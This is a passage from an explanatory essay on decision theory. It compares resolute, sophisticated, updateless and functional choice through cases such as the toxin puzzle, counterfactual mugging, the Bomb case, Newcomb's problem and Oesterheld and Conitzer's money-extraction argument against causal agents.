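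- Go up. A coin is tossed. After heads, the agent bets on red or on black with the bonus. After tails, it bets on red or on yellow with the bonus.
- Go down. The agent gets $1 whatever happens, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.

Going down gives exactly a 1/3 chance of winning the $100, however many of the 60 balls are black, because the coin evens out the unknown proportions. A sophisticated chooser foresees that after going up it would bet on red, which also wins with probability 1/3 but carries no bonus, so it goes down for the extra dollar. But going up and then betting on black after heads and yellow after tails wins in exactly the same cases as going down and always pays a dollar more. Going down is therefore a dominated plan, meaning that another available plan does at least as well whatever happens and sometimes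 better. A resolute chooser adopts the better plan and carries it out, so it gets a dollar more than the sophisticated chooser.

Gustafsson would again blame the preferences. The examples support resolute choice only for someone who thinks it reasonable to value certainty or dislike unknown odds in this way. The argument from predictors does not depend on such preferences, so it must be judged separately.

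### Risks already borne

The resolute chooser gambles at a node where, in a fresh choice, it would take the $2,400. The economist Mark Machina defends the same behaviour in a way that makes it look less strange. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he holds that a risk the agent has already run is gone because the agent has "consumed" it, but that it is still relevant. When the agent reaches the node, it should still count the 66% chance of nothing that it has just survived. It then compares a 34% chance of $2,400 with a 33% chance of $2,500, as it did at the start, and it gambles. The mother in Machina's example reasons similarly when she gives her one treat to Abigail without tossing the coin again.

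On this account the agent never acts against its preferences, because they concern whole gambles. But it has a lot to keep track of. Wakker points out that it must consider the choices it would have made on branches it missed, as well as what chance might have brought there. Suppose that a coin toss leads, on either side, to a choice between $40 and an even chance of $100. Wakker uses a valuation that gives extra weight to certainty. It scores the four plans as follows:

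- $40 after heads and after tails: 25.7
- the even chance after heads and after tails: 24.2
- either mixture of the two: 23.9

After heads, the agent should therefore take the $40 if it would have taken $40 after tails, but the even chance if it would have gambled after tails. What it should do now depends on a choice it will never face. Wakker proposes choosing the best combination for both branches, which here means $40. Machina suggests that agents can ignore events that could have happened long ago but didn't, once their influence has faded.

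Machina's reasoning does not give a hitchhiker who maximises expected utility a reason to pay. Machina holds fixed the probabilities of the branches that did not occur. If the hitchhiker also holds fixed the chance that the driver would have left it behind, keeping the $1,000 is still better. Paying looks better only if the hitchhiker also counts how the driver would have responded to a different plan.

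### The toxin puzzle

Much of the debate about such plans concerns a case from *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983). An eccentric billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner reads their intention at midnight, and the money arrives in the morning. They are then free to change their mind. The contract rules out hypnosis, enforceable promises and other outside incentives.

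Most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars, but the money depends on intending at midnight to drink it, not on drinking it. By the afternoon the money is either in the bank or not, and drinking would only add a day of illness. Someone who realises this before midnight expects not to drink, and so does not intend to. They cannot avoid the problem by deciding to intend now and change their mind later, because that is a plan not to drink.

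Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself. The million dollars is a reason to have the intention but not a reason to drink. People can no more intend whatever they like than believe whatever they like. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* separates constraints that make an intention impossible from constraints that only prevent someone from forming it rationally. Kavka's conclusion leaves open which kind applies here. If it is the second, hypnosis could still produce the intention.

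The scanner reads a present state of mind, whereas the hitchhiker's driver forecasts an act. Since the million depends only on the intention at midnight, a naive chooser who had not thought about the afternoon might earn it and then pour the toxin away, though Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, thinks that the billionaire would see through the chooser's plan. The driver would not be fooled. The other two choosers fare as they do in the hitchhiker case. A sophisticated chooser foresees that it would not drink and gets nothing, while a resolute chooser intends to drink, receives the million and drinks.

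### Gauthier on ways of deliberating

The philosopher David Gauthier agrees with McClennen that drinking the toxin is rational, and even required, if the agent did well to adopt the plan. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he follows Parfit in starting from an aim, which is that one's life go as well as possible. He judges ways of deliberating by this aim, and counts an act as rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it. By this standard, always choosing the act that best serves one's concerns cannot be the best way of deliberating, because someone who deliberates like that will not get the million.

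Gauthier holds that an agent should carry out a commitment only if it expects its life to go better than "had I not made any commitment" (quoted in Mintoff 2022, *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*). The commitment to drink the toxin and the hitchhiker's commitment to pay both meet this condition. Someone who drinks the toxin ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, and without the commitment they would have had neither. The hitchhiker who pays gets home $1,000 poorer, but would otherwise have died in the desert.

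Because the agent applies this condition when it acts, it can drop a commitment that has turned out badly. This matters for threats, because carrying out a failed threat may leave the agent worse off. It also makes Gauthier's view differ from McClennen's in the sequential Allais case. Suppose a single draw settles both the main branch and the side option. An agent that reaches the node then knows that the side option would have given it $2,401, which it prefers to the gamble. Read literally, Gauthier's condition releases the agent from the plan, while McClennen's resolute chooser still gambles.

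### Bratman on regret

The philosopher Michael Bratman looks for a position between resolute and sophisticated choice. *Bratman on Intending* (Alberts) explains that he considers resolute choice too restrictive, because it stops people from changing their plans when their ranking of the options changes. But he thinks sophisticated choice cannot explain why people should sometimes stick to an intention despite their current ranking. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 2009) starts from the role of planning in human life. People settle on partial plans, fill them in over time, and use them to coordinate with others and with themselves. To get these benefits, they have to take their plans seriously.

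Bratman's test is, roughly, that an agent should keep its plan unless it would regret having done so once the plan has run its course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this test to a puzzle by Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with 1,001 settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step looks worth taking, yet the highest settings would cause excruciating pain that no amount of money could make up for. Suppose he plans to stop at setting 15. When he gets there, he will prefer 16. If that preference is enough to change his plan, a similar one will change it again at 16, and he will end up in agony. He would regret that, so Bratman's test tells him to stop at 15 as planned.

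The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that he needs a plan. They compare him to someone who surfs the web before writing an important memo. One more second online never makes the difference, but the person has to stop in time to finish the memo. The person can stop at any of many acceptable points, with or without a plan.

Bratman's test gives a different result for the toxin. An agent that has the million will not regret leaving the toxin alone, but if it drinks, it will have been ill for no gain. So it should not drink, and if it foresees this at midnight, it cannot form the intention. Similarly, a hitchhiker who applied the test in the city would keep the $1,000, and a driver who predicted this would leave the hitchhiker in the desert. Bratman's planner can resist passing temptations but does no better against predictors than a sophisticated chooser. Many people think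 drinking the toxin is absurd, and for them this verdict counts in Bratman's favour.

### Three readings of resoluteness

"Resolute" can describe three kinds of agent, which differ in what they want when they carry out the plan.

An agent may have made an inner commitment to pay. In the city it would still rather keep the money, but it pays because it resolved to. Lotito describes McClennen's chooser as intentionally making a choice it disprefers.

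Alternatively, adopting the plan may change what the agent prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bratman's more recent work suggests that when rationality requires someone to stick to a plan, it may also put pressure on them to change their current preferences. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* finds a related idea in McClennen, whose agent adopts a rule through deliberation and then has its preferences shaped by that rule. But on this reading, a sophisticated chooser that foresaw the change would also plan to pay, so the two theories would no longer disagree about whether to pay.

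Finally, the agent's preferences may stay the same but concern whole courses of events, as with Machina's agent, so that the history of a choice matters to it. For example, it can treat keeping $1,000 after a ride that depended on a forecast differently from keeping $1,000 it found in the street. Hammond already counts any history the agent values for its own sake among the consequences, so this reading conflicts with sophisticated choice only if the history matters in some other way.

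### Knowingly doing what is worse

The main objection to inner commitment is that it requires an agent to do what it knows is worse. Someone who already has the million knows that drinking the toxin will make them ill and gain them nothing. Gauthier compares drinking with never having made the commitment, but the person could also keep the million and not drink, which is better than either.

Gauthier can answer that an agent disposed to do this would not have passed the scanner. That is a good reason to be an agent that drinks, but it may not be a reason to drink. Parfit illustrates the difference with a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that a robber's threats don't work on him. He is rational to take the drug, but this doesn't make what he does under its influence rational.

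The philosopher David Velleman questions the pragmatic method itself. As Verbeek reports the argument, choosing a way of deliberating because it brings success already requires a standard of rational choice, which is what was in dispute. Verbeek replies that the pragmatic method begs the question only if accepting a way of deliberating means believing that it is correct. A pragmatist can deny that and say that success is all there is to ask for. Verbeek still does not accept the pragmatic argument. He holds that success matters when assessing a way of planning but is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it rational.

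McClennen's claim is narrower than these objections suggest. Verbeek notes that McClennen considers resolute choice superior only where the earlier and later selves agree about which outcome is best. Hammond describes a man who would like to take an addictive drug while it is harmless and then stop, but who will want to continue once he is addicted. In Lotito's account, the resolute chooser starts and then stops as planned. McClennen's claim doesn't support resolute choice here, because the addicted self does not agree that stopping is better. The hitchhiker's case meets McClennen's condition much better. With an accurate driver, the hitchhiker either gets home without the $1,000 or is left in the desert, depending on the policy, and prefers the former both before and after the ride. Both selves would like a free ride even more, but no policy reliably brings one about.

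### Whether an agent can be resolute

Even if it were rational to carry out such plans, people might not be able to. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* compares people's plans with their later decisions, using brokerage data and experiments. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but they stopped earlier than planned after gains and kept going after losses. More people accepted a risk when they could commit to their initial strategy, which suggests that some of them foresaw the problem. These results show that many people are not resolute when tempted, but not that nobody can be.

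Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, asks why an agent's later selves should cooperate with its plan. Game theorists who treat these selves as separate players predict sophisticated choice. But Jaffray points out that the selves are parts of one mind and cannot hide their intentions, so they cannot bluff or betray one another. They also share some goals. A self that cares only about its own part of the decision tree may have no reason to give anything up, but all the selves that might exist at a given time should together reject a dominated plan. Jaffray expects their willingness to cooperate to have limits.

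An agent could also avoid the conflict by not reconsidering its plan. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan because it is rational not to reopen the question. A program could easily do this by storing its plan and carrying it out without deliberating again. A philosopher may doubt that such a program makes a choice in the city, but the driver only needs to know that it will pay.

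### Computing a resolute plan

Wakker gives a four-step recipe for resolute choice: list every plan in the tree, work out the gamble each one leads to, pick the best gamble, and follow its plan throughout. The list quickly gets too long. If the agent chooses between two options five times, and chance picks one of two outcomes after each choice, the recipe requires comparing 2³¹ plans, or about 2.1 billion, even if each plan leaves out the nodes that its own choices make unreachable. Backward induction solves the same tree with 341 simple choices, but a resolute chooser cannot simply use it, because it relies on separability.

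Jaffray proposes a compromise that aims only for a plan that is not dominated:

1. Assign several different sets of probabilities to the chance events. For each set, use backward induction to find the plan with the highest expected gain. None of these candidate plans is dominated.
2. Cut from the tree every option that no candidate uses.
3. Work backward from the last nodes. At each node, the self in charge finds the best remaining candidate by the agent's real preferences. It vetoes any candidate whose continuation from that node is worse by more than a fixed tolerance.
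4. At the root, pick the best candidate that has survived.

In the urn example, step 2 removes the option of going down. Suppose the agent values a bet on red at $33.33 and a bet on black or yellow, with its bonus, at $27. If each self will give up as much as $7, the plan of betting on black after heads and yellow after tails survives. This plan is worth $35.33 from the root, and the agent chooses it. If each self will give up only $5, they veto that plan, and the agent instead goes up and bets on red, provided that doing so was also one of the candidate plans. If it wasn't, there may be no candidates left, in which case the procedure fails. More candidates make failure less likely, but each set of probabilities requires another round of backward induction. With unlimited tolerance, the agent follows the candidate it liked best at the start.

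Backward induction is unsuitable for problems with predictors. If the designer treats the driver's decision as a chance event, keeping the $1,000 is better in step 1 under every set of probabilities, and step 2 removes the option of paying. To find the plan that gets the hitchhiker home, the designer has to compare whole policies and account for the driver's response to each.

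## The case for choosing a policy from the prior

A designer can compare whole policies on the hitchhiker's behalf, but an updateless agent compares them itself, using its prior beliefs about how predictors respond to each policy.

### Wei Dai's rule

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, considers a program that has access to its own source code, receives an input containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. Other parts of the world may run the same code on the same input, as a predictor with a copy of the program might, or run different code that always gives the same answers. For each possible output, the program works out what would happen to everything that depends on its output. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

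In 2010 Dai corrected the rule so that the program picks a complete policy instead of a single output. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the program the result and offers it $10 or $20. The program gets the money only if a simulation shows that it would have named the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If the program chooses its answer to heads separately, and expects that it would say "$10" after tails, its best answer to heads is also "$10". A program that compares complete policies finds that saying "$20" after either result is worth twice as much.

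Let *f* be a policy, which assigns an output to every possible input. Let *M*(*f*, *E*) be the prior probability that the world follows history *E* if the agent's policy is *f*, and let *U*(*E*) be the utility of that history. The value of the policy is the sum over all histories:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

The agent finds the policy *f*\* with the highest value. When it receives input *X*, it returns *f*\*(*X*). The input determines which part of the policy the agent carries out, but doesn't affect how the agent ranks policies.

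An updateless agent still uses evidence. In one of Dai's examples, a program watches someone draw balls from an urn of five red and five white, and before each draw it must state the probability that the ball will be red. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that updated its beliefs would give the same numbers.

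A policy chosen from the prior can still depend on what the agent learns later. MacAskill (2019) overlooks this in an objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose someone's prior favours avocado sandwiches, but after tasting both they prefer hummus. MacAskill argues that a person who maximises expected utility by the prior would have to choose avocado. But "take whichever tasted better" is also a policy, and by the prior it has higher expected utility than "always take avocado".

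The two methods agree whenever the chance of each observation *x* is independent of the policy, and what follows *x* depends only on the act chosen there. The value of a policy then splits into a separate part for each observation:

EU(*f*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × EU(*f*(*x*) given *x*)

The agent maximises this sum by choosing the best action given each *x*, as an updating agent would. With a predictor, the sum no longer splits into separate choices for each *x*, because what the hitchhiker would do in the city affects the chance of getting there.

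### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is the case that best separates updateless from resolute choice. *Timeline of decision theory* dates it five months before Dai's rule. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000 ($10,000 in Nesov's version), but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent first learns of the setup after the coin has landed heads.

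Let *a* be the probability that Omega forecasts the agent correctly. By the prior, the two policies are worth:

- Pay after heads: ½ × (−100) + ½ × *a* × 1,000 = 500*a* − 50
- Refuse after heads: ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − *a*) × 1,000 = 500 − 500*a*

With a perfect predictor, paying has an expected value of $450 and refusing has an expected value of $0. Paying is the better policy whenever the predictor's accuracy, *a*, is above 55%. With Nesov's prize, the threshold falls to 50.5%.

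An updateless agent therefore pays the $100. A resolute chooser has no plan to carry out, because it had never heard of Omega before the coin landed. It considers the choice afresh, sees only a loss of $100, and refuses. If it had known about the offer in advance, it could have adopted a plan to pay, but Gauthier's condition would let it abandon that plan after heads, because the commitment would then leave it $100 worse off.

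This makes paying Omega harder to defend than paying the driver. The hitchhiker who pays has at least been rescued, while the agent that pays Omega gets nothing. It knows that the events in which it would have received the $1,000 did not happen.

The agent's bad luck in this case may sway people's intuitions, but a variant removes it. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. With a perfect predictor, an agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and one that always refuses ends up with nothing. Yet an agent that has seen the coin can still reason that its $100 has no effect on the prize. The updateless agent does better here however the coin lands, so the objection that it gives up real money for imaginary money does not apply.

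### Functional decision theory

Dai's formula uses the probability of each history under each policy, but it includes no method for calculating that probability. Yudkowsky and Soares propose one in functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function from beliefs and observations to acts. Anything else that computes the same function must give the same output, just as two working calculators on opposite sides of the world must agree on 6,288 + 1,048. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. It doesn't require either calculator to affect the other. It also differs from a coincidental match, such as both calculators being pink, because painting one green would not change the colour of the other.

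In their formula, the agent picks the act *a* that maximises

E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

Here *V* is utility, *P* is the agent's beliefs, *G* is a map of what depends on what, and *x* is what the agent has observed. Judea Pearl's "do" operator sets one variable to a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it. A causal agent applies it to its physical act, so a prediction made yesterday stays fixed. A functional agent applies it to the output of its decision procedure, so the prediction changes too. A causal agent also revises its beliefs to fit *x*, while a functional agent uses *x* only to determine which output it is choosing.

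Take the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. A functional agent that sees both boxes full compares two possible outputs of its procedure for this situation:

- Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- Take both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The 1,000 in each sum is what the agent takes when it finds the large box empty. When a functional agent sees the million, it still leaves the $1,000 behind. An evidential agent would take both boxes here, so it would pay not to see into them. Blindfolded, it would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem, in which it takes one box and expects $990,000. It should pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold, which does nothing except hide information. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as an advantage of their theory that a functional agent never pays to avoid information.

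Functional agents do not respond to every correlation. In a standard example, the smoking lesion, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people want to smoke and usually gives them cancer. An evidential agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion does not depend on its decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by asking what a causal agent would commit to in advance. It would commit to taking one box if it could do so before the predictor makes her forecast, but it would see no point in committing not to smoke.

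Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent picks a whole policy, as in Dai's corrected rule, though they believe the difference matters only in problems with more than one agent. They also acknowledge a large gap in the theory. Logic fixes a function's output for a given input, so an agent that considers a different output has to work out what would follow from something impossible. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, so the map *G* has to be supplied from outside.

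### Rewriting one's own rule

A further argument for updateless choice concerns what an agent would do if it could edit its own way of choosing. Imagine that Omega scans an agent, then tosses the coin, and then asks for the $100 if it lands heads. Whether the agent would rewrite itself to pay depends on its decision theory and on when it gets the chance:

| Chance to rewrite itself | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Updateless agent |
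|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Accepts | Accepts | Pays without a rewrite |
| After the scan, before the toss | Refuses | Accepts | Pays without a rewrite |
| After heads | Refuses | Refuses | Pays without a rewrite |

Before the scan, a causal agent can influence what Omega will find, so it accepts. Afterwards the prediction is fixed. If *p* is the probability that Omega has already predicted payment, the rewrite is worth 500*p* − 50 and staying the same is worth 500*p*, so the causal agent refuses. The evidential agent treats its decision as evidence about the prediction and accepts until it sees the coin. (The table assumes that the agent does not suspect it is the simulation inside Omega's scan. An agent with that suspicion might pay under any of the three theories.)

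A causal agent that expects to meet predictors will therefore rewrite itself, but the new version will follow good policies only for predictions made after the rewrite. If it rewrites itself on a Tuesday, it will pay a predictor who scanned it on Wednesday but refuse to pay an equally accurate one who scanned it on Monday. Yudkowsky and Soares take this to show that causal decision theory is not the right theory of rational choice, since its followers should abandon it as soon as they can. They report that the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept the result and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

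An updateless agent has no such reason to rewrite itself, because it already follows the policy with the highest value by the prior it still uses. This restores a version of the self-recommendation that Pettigrew demands of a correct theory, now for worlds with predictors. The result holds as long as the world responds to nothing about the agent except its policy, so it fails if, for example, someone punishes agents for being updateless, whatever they do.

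A decision rule can be bad even if an agent that follows it would choose to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the absurd rule of always picking the alphabetically first option. Given the choice between "keep" and "rewrite", an agent with that rule would keep it. The argument from self-modification can therefore count against causal decision theory, but updateless choice needs other support.

Causal theorists can also answer the argument directly. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne describe an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve can safely eat any finite number of them, but will be expelled from Eden if she eats infinitely many. Eating each piece is better whatever she does about the others, so she eats them all and is expelled. She could have avoided this by binding herself to stop at some number. Arntzenius,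 Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the fault lies in Eve's inability to bind herself, not in her decision rule. A causal theorist can say the same about an agent that wants to rewrite itself before a scan.

Meacham rejects this defence, in part because it would dismiss too many complaints, including the complaint that causal agents end up poor in Newcomb's problem. Those agents would get the million if they could bind themselves before the prediction. Meacham instead explores a rule close to Dai's, in which an agent acts on the comprehensive strategy that is best according to its initial beliefs. The defence is less useful to software designers than to philosophers, because designers can bind an agent by writing its code before any predictor has seen it.

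### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection uses a case in which following the best policy means certain death. An agent is alone in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent, predicted that it would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. If she had predicted that it would take Left, she would have put no bomb there. She left the agent a note explaining this. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and the agent will never meet another predictor.

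A functional agent takes Left. Let *D* be the value in dollars that the agent puts on its life. By the prior, the expected losses are:

- Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × *D*
- Take Right: $100

Taking Left is the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. If it values its life at $10 million, the risk of death under this policy costs it $10⁻¹⁷ on average. But the agent can see the bomb. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs says that when an agent is certain what each option will bring, it should pick the one with the higher utility. An agent that burns to death to save $100 violates this principle, while causal and evidential agents take Right.

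In the discussion below MacAskill's critique, the researcher Abram Demski answers that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. Bomb's description implies that an agent that takes Left will almost never face a bomb. Demski compares the objection to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then complains that the bet was irrational. But the case is hard because the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live, while the gambler has nothing left to decide after losing. MacAskill can agree that Left was the better policy but deny that this is a reason to follow it now.

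Dai points out in the same discussion that the case is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when no bomb is visible and Right when one is. An updateless agent that sees the bomb then knows that the predictor has made an error, and takes Right. The objection applies only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too, so that the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated. A selfish agent could reason that taking Left kills it if it is real, and that its choice makes no difference to itself if it is the simulation, so it should take Right. Dai concedes that updateless choice cannot capture this reasoning, because its utilities attach to whole histories of the world and do not single out any part of a history as "me". Dai considers this a problem for people, who may be selfish in this way, but not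 for AI systems, because designers don't need to give them this kind of selfishness.

Bomb also depends heavily on the predictor's tiny error rate. If the agent values its life at $10 million and the predictor errs more than once in 100,000 predictions, taking Right is the better policy and all the theories agree. The case remains a problem for anyone who thinks updateless choice is rational in every conceivable situation. It matters less to a designer, who would have reason to build an agent that takes Left only if they expected it to face almost perfectly accurate predictors.

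### When two things compute the same function

Other objections concern functional decision theory's account of prediction. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the theory's verdicts by arguing that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill replies to this kind of defence that most predictors would not run anything like that procedure. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. An agent following the theory would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, even though the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast. Demski is willing to accept that result when the prediction method is this crude.

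MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where an ordinary one shows none, and none where an ordinary one shows a minus. If people there read the sign as we do, the calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if they read it the opposite way, it computes the same answers as an ordinary calculator. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is right, yet a functional agent's choice could depend on it.

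The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed an earlier version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, raises the problem of impossible suppositions in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). When mathematicians assume something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If a functional agent reasoned this way, it could conclude that taking both boxes would leave the large box empty, and also that it would leave the box full.

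Demski agrees that these difficulties are serious, but argues that they will arise for any theory once agents are programs that can prove things about their own behaviour. The difficulties also don't affect every updateless agent. If the problem specifies the decision tree and the predictor's response to each policy, as in the cases of Omega and the driver, the agent can compute the value of every policy without supposing anything impossible. Functional decision theory is more ambitious because it is meant to explain how an agent could work out those responses for itself.

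### What it means to do better

The main argument for updateless and functional agents is that they end up with more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents are compared. Among agents who have already received a blackmailer's demand for $1, those who pay to avoid ruin do better than those who refuse. But agents known to refuse may receive fewer demands and so do better overall. Schwarz thinks the fairer test is how well a theory's choices turn out across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He admits that he cannot prove this to someone who prefers the other test.

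Sjölander complains that writers on both sides claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes judging a theory by how a population would fare if some intervention, such as education, made everyone in it follow the theory. But this definition doesn't specify when the intervention happens, and the measure includes the predictors' response only if the intervention comes before they make their forecasts.

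Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They admit they cannot define fairness precisely. For example, someone might keep a copy of a functional agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but a functional agent can never escape it, while other agents can.

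Schwarz describes a case where functional agents seem to do worse without anyone punishing them. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So the theory recommends that he have children, and he is miserable. A causal agent in his place would not have children and would have a better life. One commenter objects that if every ancestor had reasoned this way, the first in line, who had no father whose choice depended on his own, would have had no children. Schwarz answers that he meant only a likely connection between father and son, which avoids the contradiction.

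The case shows that an updateless agent's choice can depend heavily on what it cares about. Judged from the prior, a policy of having children raises the chance that the man exists, and in the story he values existing. If he cared only about how well his life goes given that he exists, this argument for having children would no longer apply.

MacAskill and Schwarz each suggest a way to gain the benefits without accepting the theory. MacAskill would evaluate agents and acts separately, both by their effects. It can then be right to be someone who pays the driver even though paying is wrong, which resembles Parfit's view. Schwarz would change what agents want. An agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer, so it should refuse even under causal decision theory. Schwarz says that if he had to design an agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal agent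 that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise, an assumption that is less safe for software that others can copy and run.

### A learning agent that compares policies

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents a small agent that chooses among policies and tests it in Newcomb's problem. The paper starts from a limitation of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which acts to take. Such methods usually assume that the environment responds to the agent's acts and not to its policy. James Bell and colleagues (2021) had found that agents that learn the value of each act can settle only on policies that still look best when the prediction is held fixed, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes.

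An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them. It evaluates each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis, and that reward may depend on the policy itself. In the experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent could choose any probability *p* of taking only the opaque box. A predictor with accuracy α read this policy and predicted one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward is therefore

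10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*).

Raising *p* changes the reward in proportion to 20α − 11, so the agent should always take one box if α is above 0.55 and always take both if it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy is worth $5.50.

| Predictor's accuracy | Always take one box | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.90 | $9.00 | $2.00 |
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

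The threshold is the same as for Omega's $100 and $1,000 because in both cases the agent gives up a tenth of the prize. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently picked the best policy and earned the corresponding reward. The researchers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The result confirms that the program compares policies correctly, but it doesn't show that an agent could discover from experience that someone is predicting it.

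The design also lets the agent take in evidence while still judging policies by their value at the start. When an observation rules out a branch, an ordinary Bayesian agent drops that branch. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps the branch's expected value as a fixed sum and adds it to the value of what remains. If Omega is a perfect predictor and makes its offer after heads, the policy of paying would be worth −50 from the heads branch plus 500 carried over from tails, for a total of 450. Refusing would be worth nothing, so the agent would pay. The Newcomb experiment did not test this feature, because the agent's beliefs never changed during it.

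## Which agents lose money to predictors and traders

A causal agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem misses the larger prize but still gains $1,000. An agent that can be made to lose money is in more danger, because other people have a reason to seek it out. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a sale in which causal agents lose money they could have kept by not buying.

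### The adversarial offer

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, so both boxes hold $3 if she predicted no purchase. Both parties believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer has no coin or other source of randomness that the seller cannot predict.

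A causal agent treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let *p*₀ be the probability it gives to her having predicted no purchase, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that she predicted box 1 and box 2. Box 1 then holds $3 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Buying that box is worth at least

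½ × 3 − 1 = $0.50,

and the agent buys. But the box it buys holds money only if the seller made a mistake, which happens 25% of the time. On average the agent gets

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25.

An evidential agent does the second calculation before it decides, so it buys nothing. Updateless and functional agents also buy nothing, because that policy is worth $0 and buying either box is worth −$0.25. Once the causal agent has paid, it too expects to lose money, because it knows which box it chose and thinks that box is probably empty. It then wishes it had bought the other one.

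The seller can profit even if she is right less than 75% of the time. A causal agent always buys a box, so guessing at random which one it will buy works half the time. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects the agent to leave. The agent still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, while the seller makes 1 − 0.45 × 2.10 = 5.5 cents per sale. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

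The same reasoning can make a causal agent turn down a bargain. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death has already predicted which city he will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. He can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. A causal agent in his position wants to flee if he expects to stay, and to stay if he expects to flee. The causal theorist James Joyce proposes that he settle on the probability of staying that makes the two options look equally good, which is 50.05%. He then values his position at $499,500, although he is certain to die. Suppose someone now offers him, for $1, a coin that even Death cannot predict. Letting the coin decide would give him a real 50% chance of survival. But he already reasons as if he had about that chance, so he sees no benefit in the coin and declines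 it.

### Paying to avoid one's own choice

The adversarial offer costs a causal agent money only on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer can pay her $0.20 to cancel the offer. The buyer knows all of this in advance.
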